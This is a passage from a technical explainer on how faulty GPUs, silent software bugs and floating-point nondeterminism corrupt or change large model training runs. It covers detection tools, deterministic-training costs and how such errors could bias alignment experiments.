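3. Finding the faulty group can take hours. Once operators have isolated it, training resumes within an hour.
4. Away from the main run, the software replays the problematic step on the suspect group and on a healthy one. This time it compares all the intermediate results. The first mismatch identifies the faulty GPU, usually in less than another hour.

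The hashes in the first stage slow training by less than 4%. The method also requires deterministic training throughout the run, because without it, healthy machines would also produce different results.

SDCHunter can be used only after someone notices a problem, and it finds the fault only if the fault occurs again during the replay. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs made an error in every replay, and others in only one of 100 million. If a fault appears once in 10,000 replays, finding it by ordinary replay could use almost three times as much computing as the whole training run.

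More detailed checking doesn't always help. Comparing results after every operation made the job take almost eight times as long. It also changed the timing on the chip, and two defective GPUs then made fewer errors.

Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter found 100% of the confirmed defective GPUs in production, but a defective GPU that it missed might never have been confirmed, and so would not have been counted. Its 91% detection rate with injected faults is a fairer measure, although those faults may have been easier or harder to find than real ones.

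Google's Gemini 2.5 run used a faster version of the same idea, which Google calls split-phase detection. When a step produced suspicious measurements, the system immediately repeated it. If the results differed, it compared checksums from each chip to find the source. Google reports that it replayed about 0.25% of steps and found real corruption in 6% of those replays, or about one in every 6,700 training steps. The system usually found a newly faulty chip within minutes. It could miss errors that left the measurements looking normal, such as the query and key errors in Xia and colleagues' experiments.

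### Checksums

A checksum can test a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Let C = AB, and let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows, so

C**1** = (AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side adds up each row of C. The right side adds up each row of B first and then multiplies the sums by A. For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying these sums by A also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip computed 54 instead of 50, the second row of C would add up to 97, which doesn't match the 93 on the right side.

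The check takes little compute because it works with sums instead of whole matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, whereas the check needs about 17 million multiplications and 50 million additions.

Rounding makes the two sides of the checksum comparison differ slightly even on healthy chips, so the software has to ignore small differences and can miss small errors. When Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty nodes, the method raised frequent alarms on only one. They had to use 32-bit numbers for this test because the method raised false alarms on healthy nodes with BF16, a number format common in training.

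AEGIS can detect smaller errors because it computes its checksum before the chip rounds the result. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits, and AEGIS uses these more precise values. In tests with injected errors, the errors had to be roughly 10,000 times larger for checksums of the rounded results to detect them as reliably. If a checksum difference looks suspicious, AEGIS saves the relevant rows and repeats that part of the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be waiting for other pipeline stages.

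A checksum can miss two errors in the same row that cancel out, and it covers only the operations for which engineers have written a check. In production, AEGIS also checks only a sample of the multiplications to save time.

### Computing everything twice

The most direct check is to compute a result twice and compare. Doing this for a whole run would roughly double the computation, so researchers look for ways to get a second result with less of it.

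Ma and colleagues propose adding one extra data-parallel replica that repeats the work of a different replica at each step and compares the gradients. With 128 replicas, this would need 0.8% more chips, but it would check each replica only once every 128 steps. An intermittent fault could easily occur between two checks.

AEGIS uses calculations that the training software already repeats. To save memory, many runs discard intermediate results after the forward pass and compute them again for the backward pass. AEGIS stores a short fingerprint of the first result and compares it with that of the second. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS detected, partly because it covers more operations than the checksums do. In production, the two methods together slowed training by 0.86%.

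SpareTrain (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the full computation. Xia and colleagues explain that it reduces the overhead by using these existing repeats and the time when GPUs are idle. Their system, TrainSDC, recomputes only the queries and keys. For other forward computations, it looks for unusual changes in the size of the results, and in the backward pass it scales the gradients so that a flipped bit is less likely to make a gradient enormous. TrainSDC slowed the training of two small models by 1.65% and 6.76%. When the team corrupted 100,000 values at a time, unprotected training failed, but the protected models ended up close to normal.

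However, repeating a calculation on the same chip can miss a permanent fault, which could produce the same wrong answer both times. Lei and colleagues report that every fault they found was intermittent, but their method would be less likely to find permanent ones. At least one of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs gave wrong results every time in one number format. Repeating the calculation on a second chip is therefore safer, although it costs more.

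To find incidents that AEGIS had missed, Lei and colleagues replayed training jobs and investigated unexplained failures. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error had occurred outside the layers that AEGIS protects. They acknowledge that other faults could have escaped all of these checks.

### Could corruption change how safely a model behaves?

These five studies measured loss, weights, perplexity and test accuracy after corruption, but not refusals, deception or any other safety behaviour. They show that faulty hardware can destroy a model's ability to do a task and can reduce test scores without an obvious change in perplexity. It is an open question whether faulty hardware could weaken refusals while leaving a model otherwise normal.

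The fine-tuning results give some reason to check. On CosmosQA, most of the faulty nodes that had any effect changed around 5% of the answers, but accuracy moved by about one percentage point or less because the changes largely cancelled out. Safety tests often count rare events, so a few changes in one direction matter more. If a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 500 requests, changing 5% of its responses could raise the number to 35 in the worst case. But a second seed changed slightly more of the CosmosQA answers than corruption did, so there is no evidence yet that faulty chips affect such measurements more than ordinary variation between seeds does.

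Researchers could answer the question directly with the same experimental design. They would fine-tune a chat model on faulty and healthy servers and measure harmful answers before and after. They would then compare the differences with those from many random seeds, since one extra seed, as in the existing study, would not be enough.

A team can more easily test for suspected corruption in its own experiment. If only one seed in the customer-service experiment gives a high rate of harmful answers, the team can repeat that run in deterministic mode on a different server of the same type. If the weights match exactly, a faulty chip is a very unlikely explanation. If they don't, repeating the run on a third server can help show which server is faulty, provided that healthy servers are known to produce matching weights. Repeating the run on the original server is a weaker test, because a permanent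 fault could reproduce the same wrong model.

If a team trains all its control models on one server and all its treated models on another, a single bad GPU could create a difference between the two groups that persists across every seed. Assigning runs to servers at random when planning the experiment avoids this and takes almost no extra work.

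## How do software errors spoil a run that appears healthy?

A silent software error is a bug that makes a program compute wrong numbers without stopping the run or producing an error message. A faulty chip can do the same, but a bug affects every machine that runs the code. A team can therefore repeat a run on another server, get an identical weight file and still have the wrong model.

In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent errors, mostly from public bug reports, whose causes developers had already found. Users' code and training frameworks each caused 32% of the errors, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%. The team chose well-documented cases, so the collection doesn't show how common such errors are, and it can't include those that nobody has noticed.

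### Why the loss can still fall

Let g be the correct gradient and g′ the one that the software computes. In simple gradient descent with a small learning rate η, one step changes the loss by about

−η (g · g′)

where g · g′ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. The loss falls whenever this sum is positive, so g′ can be quite wrong as long as it points roughly the same way as g. A program that ignores a third of every batch, for example, still learns from the rest.

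Several kinds of bug can therefore leave a normal-looking loss curve:

- **Copies of a weight drift apart.** Under tensor parallelism, each GPU still keeps a full copy of some small parts of a layer. If the GPUs update these copies with different gradients, they no longer hold the same model.
- **The software scales a gradient wrongly.** If a bug halves every gradient, Adam mostly cancels the error, because the number by which it divides the average gradient is halved too. But suppose the loss has one part that rewards helpful answers and another that penalises harmful ones. If the bug halves only the second part's gradient, the model trains with half the intended penalty.
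- **Two frameworks use different loss masks.** A loss mask determines which tokens count towards the loss. In fine-tuning on dialogues, developers may want to count only the assistant's words. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, describe a mismatch between the masks of Megatron and FSDP, two systems for distributed training.
- **A race corrupts a few numbers.** In a race condition, the result depends on which of several parallel threads happens to act first. The error may appear only occasionally and in a tiny part of the model.

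### Five days looking for a race

Zhou and colleagues describe a race condition in a ByteDance run that trained a model for images and text on about a thousand GPUs. The bug was in the kernel that computes gradients for the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token. The kernel got a few of these gradients wrong when it processed rare combinations of tokens.

The loss exactly matched that of a correct run through step 3,080. The race occurred in that step's backward pass, and the optimizer used the wrong gradients to update one GPU's part of the table. In the forward pass of step 3,081, that GPU read the damaged rows and passed the results to the GPUs that shared the layer, and the error spread from there to later layers. The loss was now about 0.00001 away from the correct run's, on a value above 4.

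Engineers began to investigate after an alert about the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient. They spent five days repeating the run, changing settings and swapping kernels, without finding the cause. The symptoms appeared at different steps and in different layers each time. They also focused on the forward pass where they saw the symptom, although the error had occurred in the preceding backward pass.

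The bug returned in a later run, near step 1,535. This time the engineers used an early version of OpGuard, a debugging system that compares two runs bit by bit. It didn't cover the faulty kernel, but it identified the next operation that read the damaged rows. A one-line change to the gradient code made the results repeatable. One more test identified the kernel, which had been part of PyTorch for seven years.

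The engineers estimate that inspecting the results and confirming the cause took 15 minutes, excluding the time needed to rerun the job with OpGuard switched on. Zhou and colleagues don't report whether the finished model was worse, so it is unclear how much harm the race did.

### Finding the first bit that differs

To use OpGuard, engineers choose a reference run and start it from the same checkpoint as the suspect run, with the same data and random choices. They also hold the kernels and the order of additions in the all-reduce fixed, so that ordinary rounding differences don't hide the error. OpGuard then records a 32-bit fingerprint of the inputs and outputs of each main operation, such as an attention block. It matches the operations of the two runs and reports the first pair whose fingerprints differ.

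Each bit of the fingerprint records whether the corresponding bit positions in the data contain an odd or even number of ones. Changing any single bit therefore changes the fingerprint, but swapping two rows does not, and two identical errors can cancel each other out.

ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard to diagnose 20 production problems. In 13 of them, the first difference appeared in the first step of the comparison, so even a very short test can find many bugs. The latest appeared at step 4,955. Two of the 20 problems came from faulty hardware, and at least one was hardly an error, because machines with different network layouts had added the same gradients in a different order. A differing bit shows where two runs diverge, but engineers still have to decide whether either run is wrong and, if so, which one.

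The method's main weakness is that it can't find an error that both runs share. In nine of the 20 cases, the reference was another run of the same training software. This can expose a race condition, which is unlikely to corrupt the same numbers twice. But if the software always scales the loss wrongly, both runs contain the same wrong bits and OpGuard reports no difference. Engineers then need a reference without the bug, such as an older version of the code or a different framework.

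A smaller replay can also fail to reproduce the problem. One failure on 1,024 machines did not recur when engineers replayed the job on 512, because the faulty machine wasn't among them. OpGuard's usual debugging mode makes a job take 25–45% longer, which is acceptable for a replay but a long delay for a whole run.

### Comparing with a single-GPU version

Distributed code is more complicated than code for one GPU, so a simple single-GPU program is a natural reference. But splitting a matrix across GPUs normally changes the order of additions, and the bits will not match even if both programs are correct. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, deal with this by estimating how large the rounding differences should be:

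1. TTrace runs one training step on a single GPU. It then repeats the step with the inputs changed by about the size of one rounding error, and measures how much the results change in each part of the model.
2. It runs the distributed program with the original inputs and weights, puts the split results back together, and compares them with the single-GPU results.
3. If the relative difference is much larger than the one found in the first stage, TTrace reports a bug. To find the source, it gives each part of the model the same input in both programs, so that an error in one layer can't affect the next.

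In one example, a bug made the distributed program look up the wrong rows of the embedding table. The loss curves didn't differ by 3% until about step 4,000, which took 6 hours and 40 minutes to reach on the single-GPU reference. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. The paper plots the errors caused by two of the bugs, and these were about 100 times the size of a rounding error, so the threshold didn't need to be very precise.

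TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that the team reproduced from NVIDIA's training software, and three new ones. The bugs included wrongly scaled losses and copies of weights that should have stayed identical across GPUs but didn't. However, the reference program that TTrace compares against has to fit on one GPU, so teams must test large models in a reduced version, which might not trigger the same bug. TTrace also misses errors that both programs share, such as the same wrong loss mask, because their results agree.

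Thresholds can miss very small errors too. When Zhou and colleagues tried TTrace on their 20 production problems, it detected 11. It missed race conditions and cases where only a few numbers were wrong. The test wasn't neutral, because TTrace competes with their own system and they had to adapt it to jobs with no single-GPU version, but the result fits how the method works.

### Learning rules from working programs

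Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built TrainCheck, which learns rules from other programs that work correctly and checks whether a new run breaks them. It doesn't need a second run of the same job. The team's main example is BLOOM-176B, an open language model trained on 384 GPUs in 2022.

BLOOM's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the model, were small enough for every GPU to keep a full copy. A bug in DeepSpeed, a library for distributed training, clipped large gradients for these layers on the first GPU only. The copies slowly drifted apart while the loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed the problem after 10 days, while investigating another one, and needed 9 more days to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and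 4.7% after 4,000.

TrainCheck could learn a rule against this error from a sample run on just two GPUs. It records function calls and fingerprints of the weights, then tries general templates such as "these two values stay equal" or "these functions run in this order". In the sample run, only one pair of weights on different GPUs matched for every 38 that did not, because tensor parallelism had split the matrices. TrainCheck therefore looks for a condition that separates the matches from the mismatches. The matching weights were the ones the software had marked as not split, so the resulting rule is that unsplit weights must be equal on all the GPUs that share a layer.

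The team tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors, only six of them from the team's own collection of 88. It detected 18, all within one training step of the error. Methods that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together detected only two. The two errors TrainCheck missed caused one program to miscalculate the number of training steps and stop early, and another to save a faulty checkpoint. Both could easily affect an attempt to reproduce a result.

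TrainCheck's rules can cover only behaviour that appears in the sample programs. Of the 15 DeepSpeed examples available to the team, just one trained a mixture-of-experts model. If the examples contain a bug, TrainCheck may learn the wrong behaviour as a rule. It also can't analyse code outside Python, and many kernels are written in other languages. In tests on working programs, the false alarm rate was under 2% when TrainCheck had five or six examples to learn from. A real bug can still produce a long list of alarms to check, and in one case 48 of 100 had nothing to do with the error.

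### What a bug does to an alignment comparison

Suppose the team from the customer-service experiment wants to protect the model's refusals. It fine-tunes ten control models as before and ten treated models with an added penalty for moving too far from the original model. The control models give harmful answers to 9% of requests on average, and the treated models to 4%. (These figures are also hypothetical.)

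Let b_T and b_C be the amounts by which a bug changes the rates in the treated and control arms. Then, apart from random variation,

observed difference = true effect + (b_T − b_C)

More seeds give a more precise estimate of the left side, but they can't separate the two terms on the right.

If the bug affects both arms equally, the two changes cancel out, but often they won't be equal. Suppose the software ignores part of every batch, so all the models learn less from the dialogues and keep more of their refusals. The rates might then be 6% and 3%. The penalty would still appear to help, but by 3 points instead of 5, and another laboratory using correct code shouldn't expect to find the same benefit. A worse bug could leave both arms at 2% and hide the effect completely.

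A bug that affects only one arm is more dangerous. The penalty may require a second copy of the model in GPU memory, so the team might move the treated arm's optimizer to the CPU to make room. If the code that does this loses some gradients, the treated models will change less during fine-tuning. They could then give harmful answers to only 4% of requests even if the penalty does nothing.

Research on mathematical reasoning has had a similar problem. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) re-examined five methods reported to outperform the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. When the optimizer was on the CPU and a batch was processed in several rounds, DeepSpeed had been dropping some of the gradients. A second bug, in the OpenRLHF framework, gave parts of the batch the wrong weight in the loss. Both bugs made the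 standard method look worse than it was.

Fixing the DeepSpeed bug alone removed most of the gap. With both bugs fixed, the standard method outperformed all five alternatives on problems similar to the training data, for both models tested. The study covers only mathematics and models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the faulty code was general-purpose, and a safety team could have used it for fine-tuning.

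### A check that tells the cases apart

The team should first run the treated arm's program with the penalty set to zero, using the same data and seed as a control run. After a few steps, the gradients in the two programs should agree to within rounding error. If they don't, the arms differ in something besides the treatment. This check would reveal the lost gradients in the example, but not a bug that affects both arms or a bug in the penalty itself.

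To look for those, the team can repeat both arms with a second, independent implementation. If the second implementation is correct, the results might look like this:

| Situation | Original software: control, treated | Second software: control, treated |
|---|---|---|
| No bug | 9%, 4% | 9%, 4% |
| Bug in both arms | 6%, 3% | 9%, 4% |
| Bug in the treated arm, penalty has no effect | 9%, 4% | 9%, 9% |

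Each experimental condition needs several seeds, and the implementations being compared must not share the component that might contain the error. The DeepSpeed bug affected the fine-tuning frameworks OpenRLHF, TRL and Llama-Factory, so a team that compared any two of them could have found perfect agreement despite both having the bug.

Some tests don't need a reference. The team can take four examples, compute their gradient in one round and then in four, and check that the optimizer receives the same gradient both times. It can also replace one example at a time and confirm that the gradient changes. These tests should use the same memory settings as the real run, since the DeepSpeed bug appeared only with the optimizer on the CPU. To check the loss mask, the team can print and read the tokens that count towards the loss in a few dialogues.

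## Why do two runs with the same seed diverge, and what does it cost to make them identical?

Two runs with the same code, data and seed can end with different weights even when the software is correct and the chips work properly. This happens because chips round each number to a few significant digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and on GPUs that order can change from one run to the next.

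### Why the order of addition matters

The BF16 format keeps 8 significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can therefore represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 is 257, exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if the chip adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which the format can represent:

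(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Chips round the result of each floating-point addition, so regrouping a sum of three or more numbers can change the total. This means that floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, is not associative, although a + b still always equals b + a.

Chips reduce the problem by adding in a more precise format. Jouppi and colleagues explain that TPUs multiply in BF16 but add the products in FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. Each addition in FP32 has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.000006%, compared with 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%, in BF16. Some error remains. In FP32, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding 2 once gives 16,777,218.

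A training step computes an enormous number of sums, including every entry in a matrix product and every gradient. A chip can add eight numbers from left to right, or add them in four pairs and then combine the pairs. Both methods are correct, but rounding can make their results differ slightly. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that two kernels can therefore produce different results even if each one gives the same result every time.

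### Where the order changes

The backward pass of attention is a well-known source of variation. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it arises in FlashAttention, a widely used set of attention kernels. A GPU contains more than a hundred small processors, and FlashAttention divides the keys and values among them. Each processor computes its contribution to the gradient of every query and adds it to a shared total in memory. The additions are atomic, so processors can't overwrite each other's results, but the order of the additions still changes with slight changes in timing.

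Qiang and colleagues ran the same backward pass ten times with identical inputs. The largest deviation in a gradient averaged 0.00024 with full attention and 0.00049 with causal attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Deterministic mode produced no deviation.

Choosing kernels by timing them can also make runs diverge, because different kernels can divide the work differently. Some split a long sum across processors and combine the partial results at the end. A driver update can also change the bits of the result, because the driver sometimes translates a kernel into machine code when the program loads.

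Jobs that share a GPU can also affect each other's results. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with VITAMIN-E*, tested sharing systems with 1,000 pairs of matching inputs. Two systems divide a kernel's work differently depending on how much of the GPU is free, and their results deviated from those of a job running alone. Systems that left the division of work unchanged gave bit-identical results.

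In the all-reduce, the order in which gradients are added depends on the network. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, can pass gradients around a ring of GPUs or combine them in a tree. With three replicas, one arrangement might compute (g₁ + g₂) + g₃ and the other g₁ + (g₂ + g₃). NCCL chooses between them based on the size of the message, the number of GPUs and the state of the network, so a failed network card can change the sum. Zheng and colleagues trained with the same configuration on five network layouts, and the losses diverged by up to roughly 0.01 within 100 steps.

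In mixture-of-experts models, the order of addition can also vary when the software adds each token's results from several experts. Routing can turn a rounding error into a much larger difference. If two experts have almost equal scores for a token, a change in the last digit of a score can send the token to the other expert, which has different weights.

The type of chip and the parallel layout don't change when a team repeats a run on the same machines, but they usually do when another laboratory repeats it. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) divided an 8-billion-parameter model across four GPUs instead of two, with everything else the same. Even before any training, this changed some of the model's top predicted tokens. It changed 18 times as many in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in BF16. Repeating the run on two GPUs gave identical results in both formats.

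Zheng and colleagues found that going from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. The training software also chose different kernels and divided the model differently at the larger size, so the all-reduce wasn't the only thing that changed. Fixing the order of operations can't make results identical across chips from different manufacturers, because the chips round the intermediate results of low-precision multiplications differently.

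### How a last-digit difference grows

Let dₜ be the difference between the weights of two runs after step t. While it is small, the next step changes it approximately like this:

dₜ₊₁ ≈ Aₜdₜ + rₜ

Here rₜ is the new rounding difference from that step, and Aₜ describes how the step stretches or shrinks the existing difference. If training stretched the difference by 1% per step, an initial difference of one part in 10 million would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps, or 0.2%. After about 1,600 steps, it would be as large as the weights. Real growth is less regular, and it can't continue at that rate forever because both runs are learning the same task from the same data.

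Adam can enlarge a tiny difference in a single step, because its first update moves every weight by the full learning rate. If a gradient is almost zero, rounding can change its sign, so the two runs move that weight in opposite directions.

Rhyner and colleagues measured how much changing the parallel layout alone makes runs diverge. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model in MXFP4 for 200 steps on one AMD GPU. In a second run with the same batches, they changed the layout every 40 steps, using up to four GPUs and splitting the work differently each time. The losses were identical until the first change and differed from step 41 onwards. The gap later reached 4.2% on web text and 3.0% on source code.

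The team also had to rule out an error in the checkpoints, since every change of layout required a restart. They did another run that stopped and resumed at the same steps but stayed on one GPU. It matched the uninterrupted run bit for bit, so the layout must have caused the divergence.

Changing the make of chip had a larger effect. When the team trained the model on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs with each manufacturer's own matrix kernels, the losses differed from the first step. The median gap was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on source code, and the largest gaps were 13% and 20%. Each step used only one sequence of 4,096 tokens, so the loss at a single step was very noisy. The gaps show how far the runs had separated, but they don't show that either model was worse.

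A BF16 run would probably diverge more slowly, because the 4-bit format was much more sensitive to the layout. But 200 steps is a very short run, and the weights kept drifting apart in Ma and colleagues' much longer comparison of faulty and healthy servers.

### Nondeterminism and the seed

Two runs with the same seed start from the same weights and use the same batches, so their gradients at first differ only in the last digits. If the seeds are different, the gradients differ substantially from the first step.

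Deterministic training, as Zheng and colleagues define it, keeps the randomness that developers want. The software still shuffles the data and applies dropout, but it makes the same random choices each time the run is repeated. In the notation M = T(c, d, s, e), researchers still control the seed s, and deterministic training fixes the parts of e that affect the arithmetic.

A team can measure the two kinds of variation separately. Suppose the team from the customer-service experiment fine-tunes its model five times with one seed in ordinary, nondeterministic mode, and the rate of harmful answers varies between 8.8% and 9.2%. It then tries five different seeds in deterministic mode, and the rate varies between 7% and 11%. The seed would then matter much more than nondeterminism for this measurement. (These figures are hypothetical.)

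The team shouldn't assume this result in advance. Yang, Deng and colleagues cite earlier research in which small numerical differences alone led to meaningfully different models. Some retrained models gave wrong answers to individual examples that they had got right before retraining. Deterministic mode would hide this variation because it would produce the same one of the possible models every time.

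### Repeating a run on the same machines

To get identical bits, engineers have to fix every sum that affects the weights, because a single unordered one can make the runs diverge.

Engineers can fix the order in which processors combine their results within a kernel. This doesn't have to make the kernel slow. Adding 1,024 numbers from left to right takes 1,023 additions, each of which must wait for the previous one. In a balanced tree, the chip adds 512 pairs at once, then 256 pairs of results, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds. Yang, Deng and colleagues built this fixed order into the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. Of the 27 kernels they tested on two types of GPU, 19 ran within 10% of the speed of the versions with no fixed order, and a few ran faster.

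Engineers can also keep the choice of kernel from varying by switching off the timing tests, but they may then get a slow kernel. Yang, Deng and colleagues developed a program that checks whether two compiled kernels always give the same bits. The software can then look for the fastest kernel within a group that gives identical results. The check is conservative, so it sometimes fails to recognise that two kernels are equivalent, and the software may miss a faster one.

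Attention is harder to make deterministic without much slowdown. In the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, processors add their contributions in a set order, so one that finishes early has to wait. Suppose four processors each hold a quarter of the keys and have to contribute to the gradients of four blocks of queries. If they all start with the first block, their contributions are ready at about the same time, and three processors wait while the first one adds its result.

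Qiang and colleagues avoid most of this waiting by changing the order of the work. The first processor starts with the first block, the second with the second block, and so on. Each then moves to the next block, returning to the first block after the last. Two processors never need to add to the same total at once, and the order of additions stays the same in every run.

With causal attention, the processors also have unequal amounts of work, because many later tokens use the early keys but few use the late ones. Let n be the number of processors, m the number of attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer), c the time to compute one contribution and r the time to add it. For many heads, the simplified model in *DASH* gives these total times:

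existing schedule: about m · n · (c + r)

ideal schedule: m · (n + 1) · (c + r) / 2

The ideal schedule pairs long tasks with short ones and would take little more than half the time. That estimate leaves out the time processors need to signal to one another and the limits on each processor's fast memory. In practice, the backward pass ran at most 1.28 times as fast. With full attention on sequences of 16,384 tokens, the new schedule was slightly slower than the old one.

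Communication between GPUs must also be deterministic. ByteDance prevents NCCL from choosing a different algorithm or number of channels when the network changes. It also sends tokens to experts in a fixed order, and its engineers rewrote the routing kernels to always add numbers in the same order. ByteDance keeps these settings on during production training because SDCHunter's replays require them. Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training also reduced debugging time by 70%, because engineers could repeat a few steps to see whether a problem came from the data, the code or a machine.

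On TPUs, the compiler makes more of these decisions before the program runs. According to Jouppi and colleagues, it controls what moves between the chip's memories, whereas some other accelerators rely on caches that manage themselves. It also packs operations for the chip's different units into long instructions, so the units can work at the same time. This makes the program's timing predictable, so a race between processors is much less likely to affect the order in which numbers are added.

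To test machines, the same program only needs to give the same result on the same kind of system. Jouppi and colleagues don't claim that results will match across TPU generations or parallel layouts. A later chip could well group its sums differently, because the matrix units have grown from 128 × 128 in the second generation to 256 × 256 in Ironwood.

### Getting the same bits anywhere

Most guarantees of identical results are conditional. Intel guarantees bit-identical results from its mathematics library, oneMKL, only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same. Yang, Deng and colleagues note that forcing the library to use particular instructions can more than halve its speed. A laboratory that wants to repeat someone else's training run on different GPUs needs a much stronger guarantee.

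One solution is to compute the exact sum and round only once, at the end. The exact sum doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, so if every chip rounds it by the same rule, the results must match. Exact summation normally takes a lot of extra computation, but Rhyner and colleagues noticed that ordinary FP32 addition is often already exact when the inputs are 4-bit numbers.

In MXFP4, each group of 32 numbers shares a scale, which is a power of two. Apart from that scale and the sign, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. In units of half the scale, these are whole numbers no larger than 12, so the product of two of them is at most 144. If all the scales are equal, a sum of 4,096 such products is at most 589,824. FP32 can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, so the chip can add these products in any order without rounding.

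The scales usually differ, which can make the whole numbers much larger. CertiSum, the team's software, therefore checks each result as follows:

1. It expresses the two rows of numbers being multiplied as whole numbers aₖ and bₖ in common units. No partial sum, in any order, can be larger than the sum of all |aₖbₖ|. If that sum is below 2²⁴, the ordinary result is exact, provided that the numbers are also within the format's range.
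2. It doesn't have to calculate that sum directly. The sum of all |aₖ| multiplied by the largest |bₖ| is always at least as large, and the software can collect both figures while it converts the numbers to 4 bits. If this estimate is below the limit, it accepts the result. If not, it can try more precise estimates.
3. If no estimate is low enough, it computes the result again with an exact method, for example by adding shorter pieces or using larger integers.

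When several GPUs share a sum, they keep their partial sums exact until these are combined. CertiSum also assigns numbers to groups of 32 by their position in the whole matrix. Otherwise, splitting the matrix across more GPUs would change the groups and their scales, so the inputs would round differently.

For web text, FP32 was precise enough for 99.2% of the matrix results the team examined. But CertiSum saves less work than this suggests, because it uses the slower exact methods directly for attention and for nearly all the multiplications that compute weight gradients. Together, these operations make up 46–68% of the matrix arithmetic in a training step.

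In the test with changing layouts, which ran on AMD GPUs, a run with CertiSum matched the uninterrupted run bit for bit in its losses, weights and optimizer state. In a separate test, 200 steps of training gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, both with one GPU and with four. However, the four GPUs in that test divided the work without splitting any sum between them, so the experiments don't show whether AMD and NVIDIA results would still match when a sum is split across GPUs. Both tests also used far fewer GPUs and steps than a large training run.

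CertiSum depends on the small number of possible values in 4-bit formats, so it doesn't solve the problem for BF16. Rhyner and colleagues expect an 8-bit version to need the slower methods more often. They cite an earlier system that can replay training on different hardware but takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary BF16 training.

### Why the reported costs disagree

Published estimates of how much training time determinism adds range from almost nothing to more than half of the original time, but they compare very different things.

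| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qiang and colleagues | Backward pass of FlashAttention-3, deterministic mode on or off | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| Qiang and colleagues | A whole layer of a language model, new deterministic schedules or the existing one | 2–10% faster |
| Zheng and colleagues | A whole training step in production, deterministic or not | Less than 0.01% difference |
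| Rhyner and colleagues | A whole 4-bit training step with larger inputs, CertiSum or ordinary sums | 11.8–60.5% longer |

The 37.9% figure applies to only one part of a training step. Qiang and colleagues explain that making the other main operations deterministic adds little overhead in large-scale training. Matrix multiplications usually provide enough work for all the processors without splitting individual sums, and a single group of threads normally computes each sum in the forward pass of attention.

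Suppose the deterministic backward pass of attention takes up 20% of a training step. Without determinism, it would run at full throughput and need 62.1% of that time, or 12.4% of the original step, so the whole step would take 92.4% as long. Determinism would therefore make training about 8% slower (100 / 92.4 ≈ 1.08). An academic team's one-day fine-tuning run would take about two hours longer.

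This calculation explains much of the gap between the figures, but not ByteDance's 0.01%. For the slowdown to be that small, the backward pass of attention would have to take up less than 0.03% of the step, which is implausible for a large language model. The new schedules in *DASH* don't explain it either, because they recover only part of the lost speed. Even if the largest loss and the largest gain came from the same test, the deterministic version would still be about 20% slower than the ordinary one (0.621 × 1.28 = 0.795).

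The two papers are also hard to reconcile because both have authors at ByteDance. Qiang and colleagues report that their schedules made whole layers about 5% faster on average, and that this agrees with the company's experience on thousands of GPUs. The older deterministic kernels must therefore have slowed the company's training noticeably. Zheng and colleagues don't describe the model, sequence length or attention kernel behind their figure. Their ordinary runs may already have used some deterministic kernels, or the GPUs may have been waiting for communication, so that slower arithmetic did not delay the step.

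The 0.01% figure was measured on one highly optimised system, and other teams shouldn't expect the same. Rhyner and colleagues, in their comparison of systems, cite a figure of 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core training software. That is probably a better guide to what well-supported software can achieve when the machines and layout stay the same.

Meta's deterministic test, described by Salpekar and colleagues, checks one server at a time to find machines that occasionally compute wrong numbers. It uses the same data in every run, switches off FlashAttention's optimisations and the timing tests that choose between kernels, and forces NVIDIA's neural network library to use deterministic algorithms. Engineers then compare the checkpoints from many runs and look for one that differs. Switching off FlashAttention's optimisations slows attention, but this matters little in a short diagnostic test.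 A full training run may not need to switch them off, since FlashAttention-3 has its own deterministic mode.

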